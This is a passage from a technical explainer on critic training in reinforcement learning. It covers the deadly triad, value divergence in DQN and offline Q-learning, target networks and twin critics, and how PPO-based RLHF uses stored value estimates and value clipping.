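Their paper ends with a critic that diverges even on the policy's own data. Under this policy, the agent visits three states equally often and never earns a reward, so the true values are all zero. A single parameter sets the critic's predictions for all three states. As the parameter grows, the predictions, plotted as a point in three-dimensional space, spiral outwards from the origin.

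For any point on the spiral, the TD target is the same point rotated by a fixed angle and moved slightly closer to the origin. If the critic could move straight to its target, it would circle inwards to the correct answer. But it can only produce points on the spiral, and the one nearest to the target is further out than its current point. Each update therefore increases the parameter, and both the parameter and the predictions grow without bound.

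This is why accounts of the triad can seem to contradict each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that any two of the three ingredients are safe together, while *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that two may already be enough for instability. The first statement holds for linear critics, but the spiral example shows that it does not always hold for nonlinear ones. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their critic somewhat contrived and left open whether an ordinary neural network could behave this way.

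### Impossible values in Atari games

The largest study of how often deep networks diverge in practice is *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which contains all three ingredients, on Atari video games. A DQN predicts the return of each joystick action. It trains on stored past experience, and its target is the observed reward plus the highest prediction among the next actions. The researchers ran each of 336 configurations three times on each of 57 games, for a total of over 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each.

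They clipped rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. They called any larger prediction soft divergence. No run diverged to infinity, but soft divergence was common, occurring in 61 percent of runs with the basic form of Q-learning.

| Change to basic Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap after 1 step → after 10 steps | 94% → 21% |
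| Small network → larger network | 53% → 67% |
| Sample old experience evenly → strongly favour large TD errors | 52% → 77% |

Relying more on observed rewards made by far the biggest difference. Favouring transitions with large TD errors, which makes the data more off-policy, did harm as expected. The effect of network size surprised van Hasselt and colleagues, who had predicted that a more flexible network would behave more like a table with separate entries. The larger networks nevertheless played better.

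Predictions often climbed above a million and then came back below 100. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable parameter $u$ to the critic in the two-state example, so that the predictions became $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, the values also shot up and then returned to zero. Runs with impossible values generally played worse, though some did reasonably well with predictions around 1,000, probably because the predictions still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

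Part of the inflation has a cause outside the triad. Q-learning takes the highest of several noisy predictions, which tends to be too high. Correcting for this reduced soft divergence to 33 percent. Bootstrapping from a target network, a separate and slowly updated copy of the network, reduced it more. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) later proved in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that a target network combined with regularisation restores convergence for linear critics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that experience replay and target networks made DQN training stable enough in practice without removing the underlying instability.

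### Self-excitation in offline learning

Networks can diverge completely when training never collects new data. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, studied Q-learning on fixed datasets from simulated robot tasks. For a recorded state and action $x$, and the next state with the action the critic currently prefers there, $x^*$, they found that the TD error grows when

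$$\gamma\, \nabla Q(x^*) \cdot \nabla Q(x) \;>\; \nabla Q(x) \cdot \nabla Q(x) .$$

The left side measures how far an update at $x$ moves the target, and the right side measures how far it moves the prediction. In the two-state example the gradients are 2 and 1, so the condition becomes $2\gamma > 1$, as before. For a whole dataset, the same comparison gives a matrix, and training diverges if any of its eigenvalues has a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call this process self-excitation.

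In tests of the theory that varied $\gamma$, the runs with a positive largest eigenvalue were the ones whose predictions passed a million. In a run with a two-layer network and plain gradient descent, a line fitted to the inverse of the error over steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, which is when the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers. With Adam, a more widely used optimiser, the theory predicts slower growth, and the values of a three-layer network did grow roughly with the cube of time.

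The loop arises partly from how small networks extrapolate. In an untreated network, training at one point could move the prediction at a distant point 4.5 times as much as the prediction at the trained point. The critic then overvalued extreme actions that weren't in the dataset and used those inflated values as targets. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, made the influence of an update fade with distance and kept the values stable.

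Yue and colleagues ran another experiment that bears more directly on text. Full recordings of behaviour help suppress divergence, because training also updates the next state's value when it samples the following step. The researchers removed this effect by keeping only a random 1 percent of the individual steps. Values then diverged in every algorithm they tried, including several designed to be cautious about unfamiliar actions. Layer normalisation raised the total score of one of these, conservative Q-learning, from 50 to 300 over nine tasks.

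The theory assumes that the actions the critic rates highest have stopped changing, and it leaves out target networks and learning from new data. It describes how a critic's value estimates diverge when it is trained on a fixed dataset, a setting quite different from RLHF.

### Where RLHF stands

PPO-based RLHF has all three ingredients whenever $\lambda_V$ is below 1, but two of them are weak. At $\lambda_V = 0.95$, a target far from the end of a response uses predictions from an average of 20 tokens ahead, twice the longest horizon in the Atari study. The data come from the current policy or one only a few updates old. The critic's targets are also based on the tokens the policy wrote, so they lack Q-learning's step of selecting the highest prediction. Transformer language models already normalise their layer activations, which should help a critic built from one, although Yue and colleagues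 tested only small networks.

Training on complete responses also helps prevent divergence. In a full response, training uses each state's value once in the target for the preceding state and updates that value once. This balance keeps a linear critic stable whichever policy wrote the text, so old responses need not make the critic diverge. If the loss weights all tokens equally, the critic learns the values of the policy that wrote the responses, and its predictions lag behind the policy now in training.

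Reusing a batch for many passes increases this lag, and so does asynchronous generation, in which an older copy of the policy generates responses while training continues. Weighting each token's TD error by PPO's probability ratio, $\rho_t$, could correct for the lag but can upset the balance. If a token has become twice as likely, its weighted update uses the next state's value twice for every time training updates that value. Reweighting by the ratio for the whole preceding text would restore the balance. Sutton and colleagues report that researchers tried such an approach and eventually gave it up because of its high variance. Systematically leaving certain tokens out of the critic's loss can also upset the balance.

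Bias and lag are therefore more likely in RLHF than unbounded growth. In a stable system errors eventually shrink, but an error shared by every prediction still has to be corrected backwards from the final reward, as in the four-token example. In a 500-token response at $\lambda_V = 0.95$, that correction has a weight of $0.95^{499}$ in the first state's target, less than one part in a hundred billion. The policy may change many times before the correction reaches the first state's value estimate.

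The Atari test for soft divergence is easy to apply to tasks with a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, where any prediction below 0 or above 1 must be wrong. The test would not detect a lagging critic, because values that were correct for an earlier policy still fall between 0 and 1.

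## Target networks

A target network is a second copy of the critic that training uses only to compute value targets. Gradient steps change the first copy, called the online critic, and the second copy follows with a delay. If $\bar\phi$ stands for the parameters of the delayed copy, the one-step target becomes

$$\text{target}_t = r_t + \gamma V_{\bar\phi}(s_{t+1}).$$

A target network holds the target constant, or nearly so, through hundreds or thousands of updates, whereas a stop-gradient holds it constant only while the software computes one gradient. During that time, an update that raises the prediction for one state can't also raise the target for that prediction.

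### Copying all at once or a little at a time

Mnih and colleagues (2015) used the first rule, a periodic hard copy, for DQN in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. DQN starts with two identical networks, the online network and its copy. At each step, it draws a batch of stored experience, computes the targets with the copy, and takes a gradient step on the online network. Every 10,000 steps, it overwrites the copy with the online network's parameters. Between overwrites, training is ordinary regression on fixed targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a compromise, because learning may be unstable if the target changes at every step and can't progress if the target never changes.

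The interval between target network updates is reported in different units. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) gives it as 10,000 training steps, which correspond to 160,000 frames of play, while van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give it as 10,000 frames. Anyone who reuses the number needs to check which unit is meant.

DQN's designers also tested it with the target network removed, with experience replay removed, and with both removed. *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025) reproduces the rounded scores from slides by David Silver, one of the designers.

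| Game | Both | Replay only | Target copy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 2894 | 823 | 1003 | 276 |
| River Raid | 7447 | 4103 | 2868 | 1453 |
| Space Invaders | 1089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |
| Enduro | 1006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |

The target network raised the score in every game, with or without replay. Replay made the larger difference in every game except Seaquest, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* calls replay critical to DQN's success. Standard RLHF has no replay store, so the last two columns are the closer comparison. But an Atari agent without replay learns from one long run of nearly identical frames, whereas an RLHF batch contains hundreds of separate responses.

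Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the periodic copy with a moving average. After every gradient step, the copy moves a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the online critic:

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow \tau\phi + (1-\tau)\bar\phi .$$

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for controlling simulated robots, keeps delayed copies of both the value network and the policy. The policy copy chooses the next action in the target. DDPG needed both copies to train consistently without diverging. On a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with full access to the physics scores 1, it averaged 0.90 on a running task and 0.95 on a pendulum task. A version without the delayed copies averaged −0.01 and 0.10. On one of the simplest reaching tasks, the two versions scored about the same.

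### The age of the copy

Applying the moving-average rule repeatedly shows that the copy is a weighted sum of all past versions of the critic:

$$\bar\phi_n = \tau \sum_{k \ge 0} (1-\tau)^k\, \phi_{n-k}, \qquad \text{average age} = \sum_{k \ge 0} k\,\tau(1-\tau)^k = \frac{1-\tau}{\tau}.$$

| Rule | Average age of the copy, in updates |
|---|---|
| Moving average, $\tau = 0.005$ | 199 |
| Moving average, $\tau = 0.001$ | 999 |
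| Hard copy every 10,000 updates | About 5,000 |

Lillicrap and colleagues used a rate of 0.001. The faster rate of 0.005 is still in use, for example in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater vehicle to follow pipelines. A moving average lags the current network by a steady amount, while the lag of a hard copy grows from zero just after an overwrite to 10,000 updates just before the next.

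Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledged that the delay might slow learning but found that the gain in stability far outweighed it. The delay could slow learning more for text. In the earlier four-token example, one-step targets moved the effect of the reward back by one token per sweep. With a frozen target, it moves back by one token per copy, however many updates come between copies. For a 500-token response and a copy every 10,000 updates, it would take five million updates for the reward to affect the first token's value. With $\lambda_V = 0.95$, the effect moves back roughly 20 tokens per copy, so reaching the first token still takes about 25 copies.

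The delay also ties the targets to an older policy. InstructGPT made eight updates per batch, so a moving average with an update rate of 0.005 would lag by about 25 batches, and one with a rate of 0.001 by about 125. At the slower rate, the lag would be a quarter of a 500-batch run. Update rates tuned on millions of steps of robot control are therefore a poor guide for RLHF.

The interval between copies matters more when more of the target comes from the critic. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared copying every 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, with 100 runs of each method. All the methods used targets spanning 20 steps, but changing the interval had more effect on those that relied more on the network's predictions along the way. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) proposes lengthening the interval during training, in proportion to $\gamma^{-2n/3}$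 for the $n$th copy, because early targets come from a poor critic and fitting them precisely wastes updates. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the interval would double about every 100 copies, but at the usual RLHF setting of $\gamma = 1$ it would stay constant.

### The two-state example with a frozen target

In the two-state example from the previous section, the critic predicts $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second, every reward is zero, and training updates only the first state.

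Now freeze the target at the copy's weight $\bar w$. The online critic minimises

$$(w - 2\gamma \bar w)^2,$$

and reaches zero loss at $w = 2\gamma\bar w$. The next copy sets $\bar w$ to this value, and the process repeats, so every copy multiplies the weight by $2\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight nearly doubles each time.

With fewer updates between copies, the online critic covers only part of the distance. After $k$ updates at learning rate $\alpha$, the weight has grown by a factor of

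$$1 + (2\gamma - 1)\big[1 - (1-\alpha)^k\big].$$

At $k = 1$ this reduces to the plain TD update, and for large $k$ it approaches $2\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is above 0.5, it exceeds 1 for every $k$, so no update interval makes this example converge.

The copy slows the growth considerably. At $\alpha = 0.1$, plain TD multiplied $w$ by about 11,500 in 100 updates. With a copy every 100 updates, $w$ grows by a factor of only 1.98 in that time, and it takes 14 copies, or 1,400 updates, for the factor to pass 11,500. With a moving average at 0.005, $w$ doubles about every 155 updates, compared with every 7 without a copy. A short training run might therefore end before anyone noticed the growth.

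A frozen target also slows convergence. If training updates both states and the response ends at the second, the best fit to a frozen target is $w = 2\gamma\bar w/5$, about 40 percent of the old weight. Each copy then removes about 60 percent of the error, however many updates it took to fit the target. Plain TD removed a third of the error every two updates.

### What restores convergence

One remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds $\eta w^2$ to the loss to discourage large weights. The critic then minimises $(w - 2\gamma\bar w)^2 + \eta w^2$, and its best fit is

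$$w = \frac{2\gamma}{1+\eta}\,\bar w .$$

The weight shrinks at every copy when $2\gamma < 1 + \eta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this requires $\eta$ above 0.98, a penalty about as strong as the term that fits the data.

Convergence doesn't make the limit accurate. Suppose leaving the first state earns a reward of 1, so the true values are 1 and 0. The weight now converges to $1/(1 + \eta - 2\gamma)$. With $\eta = 1$ the weight is 50, and the critic predicts 50 and 100 for the two states. With $\eta = 2$ it is 0.98, which is nearly right for the first state, and with $\eta = 9$ it is 0.12.

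Zhang and colleagues proved the general result for linear critics trained on off-policy data. Their method combines a moving-average copy, a ridge penalty and two projections, which pull the weights back if they leave a large ball around zero. The projections guarantee that the copy never moves far in one step, and they usually do nothing. In the notation of the stability condition above, the method converges to the solution of

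$$(A + \eta I)\,w = b .$$

The proof assumes $\gamma$ below 1, data that keep covering every state and action, and learning rates that shrink over time, with the copy's rate shrinking faster than the online critic's. It also requires features that are small relative to the penalty. Rescaling the features can always meet this condition, but it has the same effect as a stronger penalty.

For a fixed policy, a large enough penalty would give convergence without a target network. In the two-state example, plain TD with the penalty has the same threshold, $2\gamma < 1 + \eta$. The target network is important to the proof when the policy also changes, as in Q-learning, because nobody knows how to choose a penalty that guarantees stability there by itself. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on Baird's star example, where it converged even with $\eta = 0$ and without projections, while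 standard methods diverged despite a mild penalty. They did not establish when a target network is enough by itself.

Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) showed in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* that a target network alone doesn't always stabilise Q-learning. Baird's example has as many features as combinations of state and action, so the critic can represent any set of values exactly. Fitting the critic to a frozen target then performs the update exactly, which shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$ at each copy. A critic with fewer features may only match the target as closely as possible on average, and this can increase the largest error by more than the update reduced it.

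Their counterexample has two states, two actions and a single weight $\theta$. Starting from a positive weight, a full fit to each frozen target gives

$$\theta \leftarrow 1 + 1.2\,\gamma\,\theta ,$$

which grows without bound when $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6. Their remedy is truncation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the method clips the copy's predictions to that size before it uses them in targets. They proved that the average error then falls to a level set by how well the linear critic can fit clipped targets, without a ridge penalty. The proof again needs data that cover every state and action.

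Chen and colleagues also object that the ridge penalty in effect solves a different problem, with a smaller discount factor. The two-state example supports this objection, because dividing $2\gamma$ by $1 + \eta$ affects stability exactly as a lower $\gamma$ would. But truncation can leave the values badly wrong even though it keeps them bounded. In the original version of the example, where all rewards are zero and training never updates the second state, clipping at 100 stops the growth but leaves the weight at 99.

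In RLHF with a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, one could clip the target network's predictions to $[0, 1]$ even at $\gamma = 1$, where the bound $1/(1-\gamma)$ is infinite.

Both of these proofs concern linear critics. Fellows and colleagues analysed neural critics with a hard copy every $k$ updates. They showed that when training fits each target fully, every copy multiplies the distance from the solution by a ratio. The numerator is how far a change in the copy shifts the update, and the denominator is the curvature of the regression loss, meaning how strongly training pulls the critic towards its best fit. In the two-state example, this ratio is $2\gamma$.

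In Fellows and colleagues' analysis, the effect of a target network on convergence depends on the learning rate. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the target network makes no difference to eventual convergence, because the online critic hardly moves between copies and training behaves like plain TD. At a fixed learning rate, the target network can improve the conditioning of the updates, which is how evenly they shrink errors in different directions. Fellows and colleagues proved that, with suitable regularisation, some combination of learning rate and copying interval gives convergence even for neural critics on off-policy data. They assume independent samples, $\gamma$ below 1 and updates that vary smoothly with the parameters. The proof shows only that a stable combination exists, so default settings taken from another system may still be unstable.

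### Overestimation and twin critics

Q-learning overestimates values because it takes the highest of several noisy predictions, and a lagging target doesn't correct this. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved that if $m$ actions are equally good and the prediction errors average zero with mean square $C$, the highest prediction is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. The excess is usually larger than this bound and grows with the number of actions. For independent, normally distributed errors on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would average about 4.2 standard deviations.

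Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested, despite its target network. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the online network to choose the next action and the existing target network to evaluate it, so an error in one network is less likely to inflate both steps. The median score, as a percentage of a human tester's, rose from 93.5 to 114.7 with no other change. Double DQN was also much more stable on two games where DQN's values had become extreme, and the team concluded that overestimation, rather than the general instability of off-policy learning, had caused the problem there.

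In Double DQN, the online and target networks are identical just after each copy, so the correction for overestimation disappears for a while. A tuned version of the algorithm therefore used a copying interval three times as long. The longer interval helps by keeping the two networks' estimates different, which is a separate effect from holding the target still.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) went further in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two online critics, each with its own moving-average copy, and builds both critics' targets from the smaller of the two copies' predictions:

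$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_{\bar\phi_1}(s', a'),\, Q_{\bar\phi_2}(s', a')\big).$$

Taking the smaller of two critics' predictions biases the values downward. If both critics are unbiased and have independent normal errors, the smaller prediction is too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average. This is useful when something else is pushing the values up. PPO's targets involve no maximum, so twin critics would lower the values without an equal upward bias to offset, and would require training a second critic.

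The same paper contains an experiment on the delay, using a simulated hopping robot. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged at every copying rate, even without a delay. When the policy was learning from the critic, fast copying made the values diverge. The interaction between a changing policy and a changing critic may therefore be a stronger reason to use a target network in RLHF than the two-state example, which has a fixed policy.

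### Training without a copy

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) argue that normalised networks can learn without target networks. They prove that layer normalisation with regularisation can make TD learning converge, even on off-policy data. Their algorithm, PQN, has neither a target network nor a replay buffer. It plays many copies of a game in parallel and learns from the fresh experience. PQN was competitive on Atari games with Rainbow, a much more elaborate descendant of DQN, and trained up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN.

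The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that layer normalisation keeps an update from spreading to distant inputs. But PQN also learns from recent data and uses multi-step targets, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation. PPO-based RLHF shares all three features, which makes PQN a closer precedent for it than DQN.

Later work suggests that methods without a copy still often learn less from the same amount of experience. *Bridging the Performance Gap Between Target-Free and Target-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vincent et al., 2025) addresses this by keeping a frozen copy of only the network's last linear layer and sharing everything below it with the online network. Combined with learning several successive value updates in parallel, this recovered much of the lost efficiency while using little extra memory. The target isn't fully frozen, because the features below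 the last layer still change with every update.

### Target critics for language models

Target critics in language-model training appear mainly in methods that learn off-policy from stored text or past conversations. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell et al., 2022) introduced an early example, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). ILQL trains on a fixed dataset without generating new text. It learns two predictions of $Q(s_t, y_t)$, the return after a particular token, and one of $V(s_t)$.

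The target for $V$ comes from a moving-average copy of the $Q$ predictions, evaluated only on tokens that appear in the data. An asymmetric loss penalises a $V$ that is too low more than one that is too high, which pushes $V$ towards the better tokens. This avoids taking a maximum over the whole vocabulary, which would cause severe overestimation. To generate text, the system starts from the token probabilities of an ordinary fine-tuned model and raises those of tokens whose $Q$ exceeds $V$.

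*ArCHer* (Zhou et al., 2024) moves the bootstrapping from tokens to whole turns of a conversation. The critic learns from a replay buffer of past turns, using moving-average copies to compute its targets, and a token-level policy then learns from the critic's advantages. In a ten-turn conversation, the reward's effect has to travel back through only ten steps, however many tokens each turn contains, so the delay from the copies does much less harm. The critic can also be far smaller than the policy.

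*Digi-Q* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to agents that operate a phone. It trains its $Q$-function by temporal differences on top of frozen features from a vision-language model. Both critics can share the frozen features, so a target copy has to duplicate only the small trainable part.

A target network takes much more memory when the critic is a full language model. PPO already holds four large networks, and a target critic would be a fifth. A frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter critic takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, much less than the roughly 112 gigabytes that the online critic needs for its weights, gradients and optimiser state in a common mixed-precision set-up. The copy also has to process every response, which adds about a third to the computation of a single critic update.

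A moving average needs more precision than a hard copy. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. At $\tau = 0.005$, an online weight would have to differ from the corresponding target weight by roughly 40 to 80 percent for the update to change the stored value, so most target weights would stop changing. Storing the average at 32 bits avoids this but doubles its size to 28 gigabytes. A hard copy can stay at 16 bits because it involves no small increments.

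Standard PPO for language models does not use a separate target network. It stores the critic's predictions once per batch and computes the targets from them, so the targets stay fixed during the few updates made on that batch.

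## Stored value estimates and value clipping in PPO

A target network has to produce a value for any state that training might sample. PPO trains on one batch of responses at a time and then discards it, so it needs old value predictions only for the states in that batch. It can store these predictions as a list of numbers instead of keeping a second network.

### The order of operations

PPO for language models repeats the following cycle.

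1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores the finished responses, and the software adds the KL penalties to give every token a reward.
3. The critic reads each response once. Its predictions, one per token, are the stored values, $V_{\text{old}}$.
4. The software computes all advantages and value targets from the rewards and $V_{\text{old}}$.
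5. It splits the batch into minibatches and updates the policy and the critic on each. It may go through the batch several times, but the advantages and targets stay the same throughout.
6. It discards the responses and everything computed from them, and returns to step 1 with the updated networks.

Step 4 uses the earlier GAE formulas with $V_{\text{old}}$ in place of the live critic, so each value target is $\hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$.

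In verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, this step is a single loop that runs backwards from the end of each response. The code computes the value targets before it whitens the advantages, which means rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whitening first would make the targets meaningless, because the code would add $V_{\text{old}}$ to a number in different units. When a response includes text that the policy did not write, such as tool output, the loop skips those tokens, so the TD error just before the tool output uses the stored value at the next token the policy wrote.

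Storing predictions also assumes that an unchanged critic always gives the same prediction for the same text. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would make the predictions vary. Huang and colleagues disable it for a similar reason in the policy, where it would make the ratio $\rho_t$ differ from 1 before any update.

### A target network that lasts one batch

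For the states in the batch, the stored values are exactly what a frozen copy of the critic would predict. PPO therefore behaves as if it had a target network that copied the critic's weights in full at the start of every batch. For 1,024 responses of 500 tokens, the stored values take up about 2 megabytes at 32 bits each, compared with 14 gigabytes for a frozen 7-billion-parameter critic.

Updating the critic within a batch can't change that batch's targets, so feedback occurs only between batches, when the updated critic produces the next $V_{\text{old}}$.

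Stored values stay fixed for only a few updates. Huang and colleagues make four updates per batch, each on all 512 responses. Their run of a million responses contains about 7,800 updates, fewer than DQN makes between two copies of its target network. In the earlier two-state example, 100 plain TD updates multiplied the weight by about 11,500, and copying the target every 100 updates reduced this to 1.98. With new stored values every four updates, the factor over the same 100 updates is still about 1,400. Stored values make each batch an ordinary regression problem, but replacing them every four updates does little to slow a critic that is already diverging.

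The usual diagnostics can also miss the feedback that remains between batches. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so that any failure to reach nearly full reward would point to a fault in the training method. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and four updates per batch, the critic's explained variance, measured against its own targets, quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable.

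With $\lambda_V = 0.99$, the value targets in a long response consist mostly of stored value estimates, $V_{\text{old}}$. A thousand tokens before the end, the final reward has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$ in the target, less than one part in 20,000. Nearly all the rest is a weighted average of $V_{\text{old}}$ over later tokens, mostly the next hundred or so. The critic can match this average by changing very little. Setting $\lambda_V$ to 1 removes $V_{\text{old}}$ from the value target.

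### Recomputing after every update

Suppose the software instead recomputed the targets with the current critic after every minibatch. The critic predicts 0.4 for one state and 0.6 for the next, and the 0.6 is correct. There is no reward in between, $\gamma$ is 1 and the target is one-step. Each update moves the first prediction halfway to its target and, through the shared parameters, moves the second 90 percent as far in the same direction.

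| Updates | Stored target | Prediction | Recomputed target | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The prediction settles close to 0.6 with a stored target, but with a recomputed target it passes 0.6 and keeps rising, because each increase also raises the target. The example leaves out the second state's own training, which would normally pull its value back down. It also makes the stored target look slightly better than it is, because the second state's prediction still drifts to about 0.77, and this error will enter the next batch's targets.

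Recomputing the values causes a different problem for the advantages, even at $\lambda_\pi = 1$. Suppose the stored value is 0.5 and the response earns 1, for an advantage of +0.5. The critic then trains on this response and raises its prediction to 0.8. A recomputed advantage would be only +0.2, although the response has not changed. A critic large enough to memorise the batch would drive every advantage towards zero. The recomputed baseline can also bias the policy update, because it depends on what followed the token being assessed.

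The sample code in Lambert's textbook computes advantages from the critic's current predictions. With one gradient step per batch, these are the same as the stored values. Lambert says one to four steps are common, and from the second step on, the current predictions differ from the stored values.

### Gradients that leak

An implementation can also wrongly treat an advantage or target as a function of the critic's parameters, and the damage depends on where in the computation this happens.

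If it is in the policy loss, and $\lambda_\pi = 1$, each token contributes

$$-\rho_t\,\big(G_t - V_\phi(s_t)\big).$$

If gradients flowed through the values in the policy loss, training could reduce that loss by lowering $V_\phi(s_t)$, whatever reward the response earned. The critic's predictions would fall on every token, so every token would seem better than expected. Lambert prevents this by detaching the values, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this step among the PPO details that matter in practice.

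A leak in the value target can stop the critic from learning at all. If the code adds a fixed advantage to the live prediction, the critic's loss becomes

$$\big(V_\phi(s_t) - [\hat{A}_t + V_\phi(s_t)]\big)^2 = \hat{A}_t^2 .$$

The two predictions cancel and the gradient is zero, yet the logged loss would still look plausible. If the gradient also passes through $\hat{A}_t$, training minimises the squared advantage. At $\lambda_V = 0$ this is Baird's residual gradient, which is slow and biased, as described earlier. It is harmless at $\lambda_V = 1$ because the target reduces to the observed return.

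None of this can happen when the code works only with stored numbers. verl computes advantages and targets with gradient tracking switched off.

### Recomputing once per pass

There is evidence for a milder form of recomputation. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks to compare over 50 design choices in PPO and related algorithms. One choice was how to divide a batch into minibatches. OpenAI's original PPO code splits the batch into single steps and shuffles them. Because an advantage depends on later steps, the code must compute all advantages before shuffling, and they grow stale as the critic learns.

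Andrychowicz and colleagues compared this method with two that keep stretches of experience whole and a third that shuffles single steps but recomputes the advantages at the start of each pass through the batch. The third performed best. They concluded that stale advantages can hurt performance and that recomputing them once per pass at least partly solves the problem.

This is still a target network with hard copies, with one copy per pass instead of one per batch. The advantages now depend on a critic that has already been trained on the batch, but in those experiments the benefit of fresher values evidently outweighed this drawback.

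How much of this carries over to language models depends on the number of passes over each batch. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, used ten passes for the same kind of robot task, which is long enough for stored values to become outdated. The example configuration in verl's *Config Explanation* has a batch of 1,024, minibatches of 256 and a single pass, so values cannot be recomputed between passes. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, each pass is one update, so recomputing once per pass would mean recomputing after every update. Language-model minibatches also usually contain whole responses, so the shuffling that made early computation necessary for robots does not occur.

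### The clipped value loss

Many PPO implementations use the stored values a second time, to restrain the critic's updates. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the original PPO paper trains the critic by plain squared error, while OpenAI's code uses

$$\max\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \text{target}_t\big)^2,\; \big(V^{\text{clip}}_t - \text{target}_t\big)^2\Big],$$

$$V^{\text{clip}}_t = \text{clip}\big(V_\phi(s_t),\; V_{\text{old}}(s_t) - \varepsilon_V,\; V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \varepsilon_V\big).$$

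Value clipping copies the form of PPO's policy objective. It is meant to keep the value of a state from changing too rapidly, according to the annotated code in OpenDILab's *value clip*.

Suppose $V_{\text{old}}$ is 0.5, the clip range $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.2 and the target is 1.0. After a few updates, the critic predicts 0.8. The unclipped squared error is $(0.8 - 1.0)^2 = 0.04$. The clipped prediction is 0.7, which gives a squared error of 0.09, and the loss is the larger of the two. A small change in the prediction leaves the clipped value at 0.7, so the gradient is zero and this token contributes nothing to the critic's training for the rest of the batch. The table shows other predictions for the same token.

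| New prediction | Plain error | Clipped error | Effect on the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | Rises towards the target |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Rises towards the target |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.09 | None |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | None |
| 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Falls towards the target |

Clipping removes the incentive to move the prediction further once it is outside the range 0.5 ± 0.2, but it does not keep the prediction inside that range. One large step could take the prediction from 0.5 to 1.2, and this token's loss would not pull it back. Updates on other tokens can also move the prediction out of the range through the shared parameters. Engstrom and colleagues measured the corresponding failure in the policy, where the largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the limit that PPO's clipping is supposed to set.

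At the first update on a batch, every prediction equals its stored value, so clipping has no effect. If PPO makes only one update per batch, clipping therefore never has an effect. If PPO makes one pass over a batch split into four minibatches, it trains the critic on each response only once, so clipping acts only on changes in predictions caused by earlier updates on other responses.

The value clip range is also an absolute amount, unlike the policy's clip range, which is a proportion. For a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, a range of 0.2 is a fifth of the whole scale. The same setting is far stricter with Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model, whose scores on held-out summaries have a standard deviation of about 1.7.

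### When the stored value is badly wrong

The argument for clipping depends on $V_{\text{old}}$ being roughly right. If a state's true value is 0.5 and one lucky response earns a reward of 1, the clipped loss limits how far that result can move the critic's estimate. But when $V_{\text{old}}$ is wrong, clipping also limits how far good evidence can correct it.

Suppose the policy succeeds nine times in ten from some kind of state, and the stored values there are all 0.5. The critic has now reached 0.75. Plain squared error would push it further up, since the average gap between target and prediction is

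$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.75) + 0.1 \times (0 - 0.75) = +0.15 .$$

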